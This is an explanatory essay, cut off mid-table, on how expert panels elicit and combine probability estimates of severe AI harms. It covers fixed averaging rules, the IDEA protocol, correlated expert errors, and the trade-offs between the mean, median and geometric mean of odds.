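# Combining expert estimates of AI risk with a fixed averaging rule

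## What a fixed averaging rule is and when a panel needs one

A fixed averaging rule is a formula for combining several experts' probabilities into one. The organisers of an expert panel choose it before they see any answers, then apply it without making further choices. The simplest rule is the ordinary mean. Other fields pooled estimates before AI risk assessors did. Central banks average private economists' forecasts to gauge expectations, and volcanologists have pooled experts' probabilities of an eruption. AI risk assessors have taken up pooling because lawmakers and AI companies now want to know how likely a severe harm is, and experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

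*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal side of that demand. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most capable models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods but does not define them. So a company may have to produce an estimate without an agreed method.

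### Why the probabilities come from judgement

Models of AI catastrophe risk cannot be checked against past events the way an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. The catastrophes have not occurred, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and the near-misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for a record to accumulate would defeat the purpose of the estimate, which is to help prevent these events.

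Nuclear engineers once faced a milder version of this problem because they had very few reactor accidents to count. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 therefore broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events that engineers could observe, assigned a probability to each, and combined them in a logical tree to calculate the probability of the accident. This method works when the analyst can list in advance the ways the system may fail. The analyst can't make such a list for a general-purpose AI system that strangers use for purposes of their own choosing.

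AI generates plenty of data, but most of it is poorly suited to estimating risk. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, indicate whether a capability exists, but not how often criminals will use it or how much damage will follow. Incident databases suffer from selective reporting, and public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an AI system played a part. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that an analyst would ideally have either tests of every step of a harmful scenario under near-real conditions or a history of incidents. They judge the tests intractable and find the history missing, so they turn to experts.

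Other fields have turned to experts for the same reason. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* concludes that formally questioning experts is among the very few options left when policymakers cannot wait for conclusive evidence. It is still second-best, because experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to anchor on. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on experts as partly a way to make up for weak evaluations. An expert's estimate of 2% is a summary of scattered and indirect evidence, not a measurement.

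### The working vocabulary

Elicitation means obtaining a probability, or a range, from an expert by a set procedure. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines structured elicitation as a quantitative process to capture experts' beliefs. For almost every choice of method, its research team found little empirical evidence for the usual recommendations.

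An aggregation rule is a formula that combines several experts' estimates into one. The rule is fixed if the organisers write it down before they see the estimates and leave themselves no later choice. The alternative is discretionary combination, in which people settle on a single number by judgement or discussion after seeing the estimates. For example, a committee might talk until it agrees on "about 3%", or an analyst might read five answers and pick the one that seems most sensible.

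An override is a decision to use a number other than the one the fixed rule gives. Overrides can be reasonable, for example when an expert has misread the question. Because the rule gives a number to compare against, a reader can see how far the organisers moved from it and ask why. When organisers combine the estimates at their own discretion, there is no such number, and nobody can tell how much of the result reflects the experts' views and how much reflects the organisers' preferences.

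Two more terms concern whether the probabilities are any good. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about 10% happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen, and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

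The Brier score over many questions is the average of the scores on each one. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events, ten of which happen, is perfectly calibrated and scores (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09, but the forecasts don't show which ten to worry about. A better-informed colleague would give higher probabilities to the events that happen and lower ones to the rest, and would get a lower, and therefore better, score. Calibration alone is not enough for the best score, because the Brier score also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't.

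The score is poor at separating forecasts of unlikely harms, which matters for this subject. If a harm does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. The second probability is twenty times the first, but the scores differ by less than a thousandth of a point, so it takes a very large number of questions to tell two such forecasters apart. Both measures also need outcomes, and there are none for the catastrophes themselves, so any evidence that one way of combining estimates beats another has to come from other kinds of questions.

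### Five estimates and a threshold

Suppose five experts on a panel each estimate the probability that a certain AI system will contribute to a severe harm within the next year. Their answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The company's policy is to hold the system back if the risk is 5% or more.

The mean of the five answers is 10.5%, and the median, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 2%. With the same evidence from the same people, the panel would keep the system in the laboratory if it used the mean and release it if it used the median. Anyone who chooses the formula after seeing the answers is therefore also choosing the decision.

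It gets worse if that person may also discard an answer as an outlier:

| How the five answers become one | Result | Against a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 10.5% | Hold back |
| Median of all five | 2% | Release |
| Mean without the 40% | 3.15% | Release |
| Median without the 0.1% | 6% | Hold back |

Either formula will give either decision, provided the analyst may drop one expert of their choosing. None of the four rows looks outrageous on the page, and a competent writer could defend any of them in a paragraph. This is also why naming the formula is not quite enough. A rule that says "the median" and is silent about exclusions still leaves the decision open. (There are other formulas, and they give other answers again.)

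A spread from 0.1% to 40% is realistic, and if anything mild. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. Those figures concern AI as a whole, with no one-year limit, and answers to a narrower question should be closer together. But a panel's organisers should not count on the experts agreeing to within a few percentage points.

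People tend to forget the five individual estimates once they are combined into a single number. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the habit of giving numbers more weight than is justified, especially when they look precise. The combined figure of 10.5% looks precise, even though it is the mean of five estimates, the largest of which is four hundred times the smallest.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

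The case for a fixed averaging rule rests on three separate claims, and support for one of them is not support for the others.

One claim for averaging is that the panel's mean is more accurate than the figure the company would have used if it had asked only its most trusted specialist. This is partly arithmetic, because the Brier score of the mean can never be worse than the average of the members' own scores. The mean can easily score worse than the best member, but that matters only if somebody can identify the best member beforehand.

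Another claim is that a formula beats discretion. Here the formula's result is compared with the number a chair or committee would settle on after reading the same five estimates. A chair can read the written reasons and notice that the expert who answered 40% had a different harm in mind. But discretion also allows the result to be influenced by the chair's own opinion, the seniority of whoever speaks first, and everyone's wish to finish on time.

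A panel that prefers a formula can still discuss its estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their differences, and then answer again. The organisers combine only the second set of answers. The experts may change their minds, but they do not have to agree on a figure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) draws on two reviews to recommend such a mixture of group process and mathematics, and also recommends simple models over needlessly complex ones.

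The last claim is that committing to a rule in advance is better than choosing one later. Suppose two companies have identical panels. The first wrote "median" into its procedure in March, collected estimates in April and reported 2%. The second also collected its estimates in April, but then calculated both the mean, 5%, and the median, 2%, and reported the median. Both used a formula, and they are equally accurate on this question because they published the same number. But a reader of the second report cannot tell whether the company chose the median for its merits or because it gave the lower number.

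The claim about committing to a formula in advance has two parts. The first is about accuracy, and only a comparison over many questions could settle it. The second is about trust, and it would hold even if an honest analyst who chose the formula late produced equally accurate results. I would not use either part to argue for the other.

Averaging estimates, committing to a method in advance and removing discretion are separate choices. A company that announces in advance that it will use one named forecaster's figure has committed to a method without averaging. A panel that promises beforehand to talk until it agrees has also committed to a method, but one that relies on discretion. Many studies show that averages beat individual forecasters, but they don't settle whether a panel should commit in advance or remove discretion.

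Not every panel needs a fixed rule. If all five experts had answered between 1% and 2%, every reasonable formula would give a result below 5%, and the choice of formula would be harmless. If the purpose is exploratory, the disagreement may be more useful than any average, since it points to the assumptions on which the experts differ. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that thresholds registered in advance call for simpler, more repeatable models and clearer procedures than exploratory analysis does. A panel needs a fixed rule when a number triggers a decision and the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the trigger. The need becomes pressing when the person combining the estimates would prefer a result on one side.

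### Who does the combining, and what they stand to gain

Inside an AI company, employees make the estimates, and the colleagues who write the risk report combine them. Their employer loses money when a release is delayed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its February 2026 finding on the risks of automated research primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, objected, among other things, that Anthropic sent follow-up messages selectively, to employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, and it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. But rechecking only the high answers can only lower the combined estimate, even if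 nobody is pressured.

Outside reviewers have no product to release, but they need access. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of that same review, under what METR describes as a pilot arrangement, though the review appeared without redactions. METR had more freedom in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where the companies had no right to approve the public report but could withdraw silently partway through. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its reliance on good working relationships with companies affected its judgement calls, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. This admission is unusually candid, and there is little reason to think other reviewers are freer. A reviewer who also sells services to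 the developer has a plainer conflict, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report held that no organisation should do both.

Survey and workshop panels spread the conflict of interest over more people. A researcher who has publicly defended a very high or very low figure has a reputation to protect, and one who works for a developer has an employer to consider. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop that split its experts into two groups, separated colleagues from the same organisation, and included members from the public and private sectors in each group. This limits any one employer's influence on a discussion, but organisers still have to decide whom to invite. That choice matters because, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts least familiar with AI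 safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

A fixed rule prevents only one of these problems, choosing the formula after the fact. It doesn't prevent a leading question, a hand-picked panel or an expert who slants an answer. If the company commits to the mean and follows it, but replaces the expert who would have answered 40% with one who answers 2%, the result would fall from 10.5% to 2.9% and the company would release the system.

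## Asking the question and choosing the panel

Averaging five probabilities makes sense only if the five experts answered the same question. Suppose a company asks its panel, "How likely is it that our new model will enable a catastrophic cyberattack?" Each expert must decide alone what counts as enabling, how much damage is catastrophic, what period the question covers and whether the model's safeguards are working. They will decide differently, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that they did.

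Differences in how experts interpret the question can be larger than any real disagreement about the risk. An expert who believes the risk is a constant 2% a year should answer 2% for one year and about 18% for ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Experts may also make different assumptions about safeguards. Suppose one expert assumes that attackers have full use of the model and answers 10%, while another thinks the safeguards cut that risk by nine-tenths and answers 1%. If they agree about everything else, their mean of 5.5% is not an estimate either would give for either version of the question.

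Here is a version that a panel could use:

> Suppose the company releases System X on 1 January 2027 with the safeguards on the attached list, and keeps them in place all year. What is the probability that attackers use System X in at least one cyberattack that begins in 2027 and causes more than $1 billion of damage within twelve months? Count ransom, repairs and lost business. Count the attack only if System X did part of the work, such as finding the software flaw or writing the malicious code. Answer as a percentage, with as many decimal places as you need, and also as "1 in N".

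The words "at least one" turn an open-ended worry into an event that either happens or does not. The $1 billion figure matches the one in California's Senate Bill 53. The question specifies which safeguards are in place, and the experts judge how often attackers will get around them.

It does not measure how much risk the release adds, because criminals might carry out an attack on that scale without System X. To measure the added risk, the panel would have to estimate the chance of any billion-dollar attack twice, once with the system released and once with it withheld, and the organisers would subtract the second estimate from the first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from a baseline without AI for this reason.

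The answer scale needs as much care as the wording. On a form that takes only whole percentages, an expert who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to write 0%, which would mean the harm is impossible, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Safety limits in other industries are far below 1%. The American aviation regulator, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Asking for each answer as both a percentage and a "1 in N" figure also catches mistakes, since "0.01" alone might mean 1% or 1 in 10,000.

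Even carefully drafted questions can cause problems. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous, and the answers to them varied widely. On a question about the number of starfish a diver would count per two-minute tow, one participant wrote 60 and later corrected it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, the 60 would have added 6 to the mean. A question about stranded turtles could not be scored because the authorities changed how they collected and reported the data. If the organisers hope to score a question later, they should name the data source they will use and a backup.

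### The IDEA protocol step by step

After writing the question, the organisers need a procedure for collecting answers. One option is the IDEA protocol, which grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it in enough detail to copy.

In the first step, "Investigate", the organisers explain the questions at an opening meeting, and each expert then looks into the evidence and answers alone. For a quantity, such as the number of attacks a criminal group launches in a year, experts give four numbers in a set order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close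 to it when they set the limits. Beginning with the extremes makes them think about what would make the answer very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. The guide suggests restricting the stated confidence to between 50% and 100%, since a lower figure would mean that the expert expects the truth to fall outside their own range.

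Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. The reef study stretched or shrank every range to 80% confidence. If l, b and u are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, and c is the stated confidence in per cent, the new limits are:

b − (b − l) × 80/c and b + (u − b) × 80/c

An expert who gives a range of 20 to 100 attacks, a best guess of 40 and a confidence of 60% ends up with a range of about 13 to 120. The method is crude, and experts can change their figures in the second round if the new range does not match what they believe.

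The guide drops the confidence question when experts are estimating the probability of a single event. An expert who answers "between 0.5% and 4%, best guess 1%" has already described their uncertainty with a probability, and asking how confident they are would mean asking for a probability about a probability. So each expert on the panel would give three numbers for the System X question, and the organisers would average the best guesses.

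The next step is "Discuss". The analyst sends everyone a chart of the group's answers, without names, and the written reasons. The facilitator asks people at both ends of the range to explain their thinking, and the group looks for misread questions, missing evidence and weak arguments. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to score emerging issues in that field, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. Private answers also make it harder for a panel to defer to whoever sounds most confident, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

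The experts then "Estimate" again, in private, and the organisers "Aggregate" the second set of answers. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the protocol does not prescribe a formula for aggregation, although most users take the simple average. So a company that promises to "follow the IDEA protocol" has not yet committed to a formula.

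Practitioners disagree about when to show the experts background data. The guide by Hemming and colleagues recommends holding it back until after the first round, because people anchor on figures, even irrelevant ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the experts as much context as possible from the start, including past rates and incident reports. Holding the data back keeps the first answers independent, but many AI experts have never had to think about how often ransomware gangs succeed, and without a base rate their first answers may be little more than guesses. A reasonable compromise is to supply the facts needed to understand the question and save other people's forecasts for the discussion.

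The guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks to collect answers to at most 20 or 30 questions. It lets one person act as coordinator, facilitator, analyst and "problem owner" (whoever needs the answer), provided that person has no conflict of interest. In an AI company the problem owner often has such a conflict, so someone else should lead the discussion and handle the figures.

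### How IDEA differs from classic Delphi, and whether it works

The classic Delphi method also collects anonymous estimates and shows the experts how the group answered, but the experts do not talk to one another. They read a summary, perhaps with written comments, and revise their answers, often over three or more rounds. Many organisers stop when the answers converge. Convergence is a doubtful goal for a panel whose estimates will be averaged. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they are tired of being the outlier, and the figures don't show which. IDEA has only two rounds and does not call for consensus, so it gives experts less reason to conform.

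The reef study offers a fair test of the second round because the true values became known within months. The organisers assigned the 76 participants at random to eight groups of nine or ten. Fifty-eight of them completed the second round, and 45 of those changed at least one answer. Hemming and colleagues found that the groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and that discussion and revision improved both, although some revisions made answers worse. Every group took part in a discussion, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from talking and how much from thinking again a few weeks later. The practical guide cites other research in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy, which suggests that discussion itself helps.

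The evidence for the order of the questions is weaker. Both the guide and the reef study cite earlier research in which the four-question format reduced overconfidence, so that experts' ranges missed the truth less often. But the reef study attributes that gain to having experts state their own confidence level, and the order was only one part of the format. That research also concerned ranges around quantities, not the probabilities of single events. For single events, Hanea and colleagues report that many people defend asking for a lowest and a highest value mainly as a way to improve the best guess, and they say that this needs more research. Keeping the order takes an expert perhaps a minute per question, so a panel may as well keep it, but using it does not prove that the resulting 1% is sound.

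### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk, published a large application of the protocol in December 2025. The paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts gave estimates for one, and language models took the experts' place for the rest. In the scenario given to the human experts, a fairly skilled criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized business, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

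The researchers divided this scenario into ten factors, covering the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage per successful attack. They asked experts to estimate each factor at five levels of AI capability. They defined each level by the hardest task the AI could solve on one of two benchmarks, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) or BountyBench (real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them). An AI counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten. For example, an expert might have to estimate how often a gang would get into a company's network with help from an AI that could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder.

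Ten factors at five levels make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest value, a confidence level and a written reason. Over two rounds, one expert could give as many as 400 numbers. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

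To save effort, the researchers did not ask about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI, because such a step has little room to improve. If AI raised a step's success rate from 85% to 100%, attacks would succeed only 1.18 times as often. But these omissions can add up. If a scenario contained three steps at 85% and AI perfected all of them, attacks would succeed about 1.6 times as often (1/0.85³), and the model would miss the increase.

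The researchers combined the answers using an equal-weight mixture. They fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers for each factor. A computer then picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculated the annual damage. It repeated this many times. The mean of the results is the average of the nine experts' individual expected damages.

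Drawing every factor from the same expert affects the answer. Suppose an attack has two steps. Expert A gives each step a 10% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. Expert B gives each step 50%, so the attack succeeds 25% of the time. The average of these totals is 13%. If the organisers averaged each step first, they would get 30% for each step and 9% for the attack. The SaferAI method corresponds to the 13%, and it keeps each expert's assumptions about the attack together. A panel that breaks its question into parts must therefore decide in advance whether to average the parts or the totals.

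The IDEA guide also does not define a "best guess", so the researchers treated it as the expert's single most likely value, which can be far from the mean. For quantities, they used a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is the most likely value. If the damage from an attack runs from $1 million to $25 million and is most likely to be $2 million, the mean is about $5.7 million, so averaging the best guesses alone would have understated the expected damage.

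Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Some answers look like slips. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for a factor at all five capability levels.

All the estimates assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have defeated its safeguards or because they are using a modified open model. The result is therefore not directly comparable with a panel's answer to the System X question. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers can get past the safeguards.

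SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The paper calls them a "small (convenience) sample", meaning the researchers took the people who were available and did not try to represent the field. It recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at present. The researchers hope to limit experts' personal biases by combining several people's answers and following the IDEA protocol. Combining answers reduces biases that differ between experts, but it does much less to reduce biases they share.

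### Panel size and shared error

Call the gap between an expert's estimate and the truth the expert's error. Suppose that n experts have errors of equal variance s², where s is the typical size of an error, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one expert's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the errors is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

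s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

When r = 0, the variance of the mean is s²/n, so averaging nine experts gives a ninth of the variance of one expert's estimate and a typical error a third as large. When r = 0.5, the variance is s²(n + 1)/(2n), so averaging nine experts still leaves 56% of the variance of one and reduces the typical error by only a quarter.

| Number of experts | Variance of the mean if r = 0 | Variance of the mean if r = 0.5 |
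|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 s² | 1.000 s² |
| 5 | 0.200 s² | 0.600 s² |
| 9 | 0.111 s² | 0.556 s² |
| 20 | 0.050 s² | 0.525 s² |
| 100 | 0.010 s² | 0.505 s² |

At r = 0.5, the variance of the average never drops below half of s², however many experts the organisers recruit. Averaging a hundred such experts gives a slightly higher variance than averaging two whose errors are independent. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first handful of people, and after that it's better to spend effort on finding experts who differ from one another than on finding more of them.

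Colleagues share errors because they read the same internal test results, picture the same kind of attacker, and have the same employer's interests in mind. If r were 0.5 among the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey, they would count as fewer than two independent experts. Members of one school of thought can also share errors, even if they work in different places. For example, five researchers might all expect AI to transform hacking within two years because they read the same few papers. They may be right, but if the papers are wrong, all five researchers will be too.

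A panel like this also looks more reliable than it is. The expected variance of the experts' answers around their own mean is s²(1 − r), so at r = 0.5 it is half what it would be among independent experts with the same individual accuracy. The organisers may mistake this agreement for precision. They can't work out r from the answers to a question that has no outcome yet, so they have to judge from the experts' backgrounds how much error the experts are likely to share.

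Discussion involves the same trade-off, since it corrects individual mistakes but also spreads ideas, including wrong ones. Take five experts with r = 0.2, whose mean has a variance of 0.36 s². If a discussion raised r to 0.5, it would have to cut each expert's error variance by 40% to leave the mean as accurate as before. Correcting an answer of 60 to 0.6 easily achieves a cut that large. An hour spent listening to a persuasive colleague describe a favourite scenario may not, which is a reason to keep the discussion on the meaning of the question and the evidence.

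The usual ways of finding experts tend to select people who resemble one another. When participants in the reef study were asked to recommend experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. According to research reviewed in that study, years of experience and peers' recommendations don't predict who will estimate well in many fields, so selecting on them reduces variety without improving accuracy. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* recruited its 33 participants partly by asking those already recruited to suggest others, which can easily fill a panel with people who know one another. Its organisers tried to balance the panel across philosophy, computer science, neuroscience, military affairs and other areas. For the System X question, a similar balance might include someone who investigates ransomware attacks, an insurer who covers losses from them and a researcher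 who doubts that AI helps attackers much, with a limit on seats for any one employer.

Such people are hard to find. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and the field at risk, and that few people have both. They saw skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute but doubted whether forecasters could handle highly technical questions. The formula shows roughly how much accuracy a panel can give up for independence. If five colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their mean is 0.60 s². Adding a sixth colleague lowers it to 0.58 s², while adding an equally accurate outsider, whose errors are independent of theirs, lowers it to 0.44 s². The sixth colleague would be the better choice only if the outsider's error variance were more than six times a colleague's.

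## Choosing a formula: mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Once the second-round answers are in, the organisers apply their formula. The examples below reuse the five answers (0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%) and the 5% threshold. All the formulas weight the experts equally.

The mean, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool, is 10.5%, and the median is 2%. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, giving (0.5 + 2 + 10)/3 = 4.2%.

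To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisers first convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. They then multiply all n odds together and take the nth root. If the result is O, the combined probability is O/(1 + O). Here the five odds are 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.6667. The fifth root of their product is 0.0238, which converts back to 2.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some papers call this formula the mean of the log odds.

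The organisers extremise the result by raising O to a power a, where a is greater than 1, before converting it back to a probability. With a = 2, the odds become 0.0238² = 0.00057 and the probability falls to 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,770. Extremising moves probabilities below 50% towards zero and those above 50% towards 100%.

### Outliers and zeros

Only the mean would make the company hold the system back. The formulas also differ in how far a single expert can move the result:

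| Formula | Original answers | If 40% becomes 80% | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% | If 0.1% becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 18.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 3.3% | 0.94% | 0 |
| The same, with the odds squared | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.009% | 0 |

High answers affect the mean strongly, while low ones barely change it. On a panel of five, any expert who answers 25% or more brings the mean to at least 5%, whatever the other four think. With the geometric mean of odds, one expert can pull the result as low as they like by giving a small enough answer, such as 1 in a billion. One person can therefore block a release if the rule uses the mean, or get it approved if the rule uses the geometric mean. The second danger is probably greater if the experts work for the company that wants to release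 the system.

An answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero even if every other expert gives a high estimate, and a panel with one answer of 0% and another of 100% has no geometric mean. Organisers can replace zeros with a small floor, but the choice of floor affects the result, so they have to specify it in advance as part of the rule. If the expert with the lowest estimate had answered zero, a floor of 1 in 10,000 would give 1.5% and a floor of 1 in a million would give 0.59%.

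The median resists outliers because it doesn't depend on how far the other answers lie from the middle. If the two highest of the five answers were 90%, the median would still be 2%. It can also jump when the middle expert changes their answer. If that expert moved from 2% to 9%, the median would move to 9% too.

On questions about rare harms, trimming one answer from each end nearly always lowers the mean. The low answers cluster near zero, so dropping one makes little difference, while dropping the highest can remove most of the total. This is why trimming reduced the mean from 10.5% to 4.2%.

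### Merging events and updating on evidence

A formula should give the same total risk whether the organisers ask about one harm or divide it into parts. Suppose they ask separately about a catastrophic cyberattack by criminals and one by a state, counting only the first such attack so the two can't both occur. Expert A gives 1% to criminals and 19% to states. Expert B gives the reverse, so both put the total risk at 20%.

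Suppose two experts each put the total risk at 20%, but one assigns 19% to criminals and 1% to states, and the other does the reverse. The mean is 10% for each part, which adds up to 20%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.6% for each part, or 9.3% in total, less than half of either expert's total. The median can do worse. If a third expert gives 1% to each part, the median for each part is 1%, which adds up to 2%, although the median of the three experts' totals is 20%. A company that used the median or the geometric mean of odds could therefore lower its reported risk by splitting the question.

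The geometric mean of odds is consistent in a different way, because it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose one expert answers 10% and another 1%, and both then see evidence they consider ten times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten. The organisers can average the old answers and multiply the combined odds by ten, or let the experts update and average the new answers. With the geometric mean of odds, both methods give 25.1%. With the mean, the first gives 36.8% and the second 30.9%. Statisticians call a formula "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference.

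It is unclear whether a panel should want this property. The expert who answered 10% had, in effect, given the report a higher chance of appearing, so its appearance is a reason to trust that expert more. If the organisers reweight the experts by how well each predicted the report, the mean also gives 36.8% by both routes. The mean's apparent flaw comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has favoured one expert.

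No fixed-weight formula that uses more than one expert can pass both tests. When there are three or more possible outcomes, a formula must be a weighted mean if it handles merged events correctly and gives zero whenever every expert does. But a weighted mean with fixed weights passes the updating test only if one expert has all the weight. Genest and Zidek reviewed results of this kind in 1986. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) cite that review as an example of judging formulas by their formal properties, then compare formulas by calibration instead, which is more useful to someone who has to act on the number.

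### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Averaging well-calibrated experts does not usually produce a well-calibrated forecast. Suppose two analysts estimate which of many companies will suffer a serious breach this year, and 10% of them will. Each analyst runs a separate check that flags 60% of the companies that will suffer a breach and 20% of those that won't. An analyst who sees a flag answers 25%, and one who sees no flag answers 5.3%. Those are the true frequencies given one check, so both analysts are perfectly calibrated. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

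| Checks that flag the company | Share of companies | Mean of the two forecasts | Companies that suffer a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.2% | 25% | 50% |
| One | 33.6% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Neither | 59.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% |

The mean is too low when both checks flag a company and too high when neither does, because each analyst's estimate uses only one piece of evidence, while the organisers, who see both answers, have two. The median and the geometric mean of odds have the same problem, since any average of 25% and 25% is 25%.

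Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. The average is also insufficiently sharp, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). Hora (2004) examined the same problem for estimates of quantities in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that the problem grows as the forecasts spread further apart.

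Real experts are often overconfident, though, and the mean's tendency towards underconfidence then becomes useful. The same review notes that Hora found, in theory and in data, that averaging overconfident experts' forecasts can give a better-calibrated forecast than any of them alone. Gneiting and Ranjan explain the mean's success similarly, saying that averaging tends to widen a forecast, which helps if the individual forecasts were too narrow. A panel therefore needs to know whether its experts are overconfident before it corrects the average for underconfidence.

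### The case for extremising

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that an average may need to be moved away from 50%. One of their reasons is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. If the best possible estimate is 99%, an expert can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by as many as 99. The median does not have this problem, and arguably neither does the mean of the log odds.

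Their other reason applies to every kind of average. A careful forecaster who knows that some evidence is missing will give a less extreme answer than the available evidence suggests. Each forecaster is right to do so, but if they are missing different evidence, the group as a whole has more of it than any one member. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of an analyst in Russia and another in the United States who both follow their local news. Baron and colleagues write that if everyone answered 60% on the basis of different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident.

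They tested the idea in a forecasting tournament on world events, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In its first year 1,973 people took part. For 80 questions with two possible answers, the researchers looked for the power a that gave the lowest Brier score. They did this separately for people who rated themselves more and less expert on each question:

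| Forecasters and formula | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
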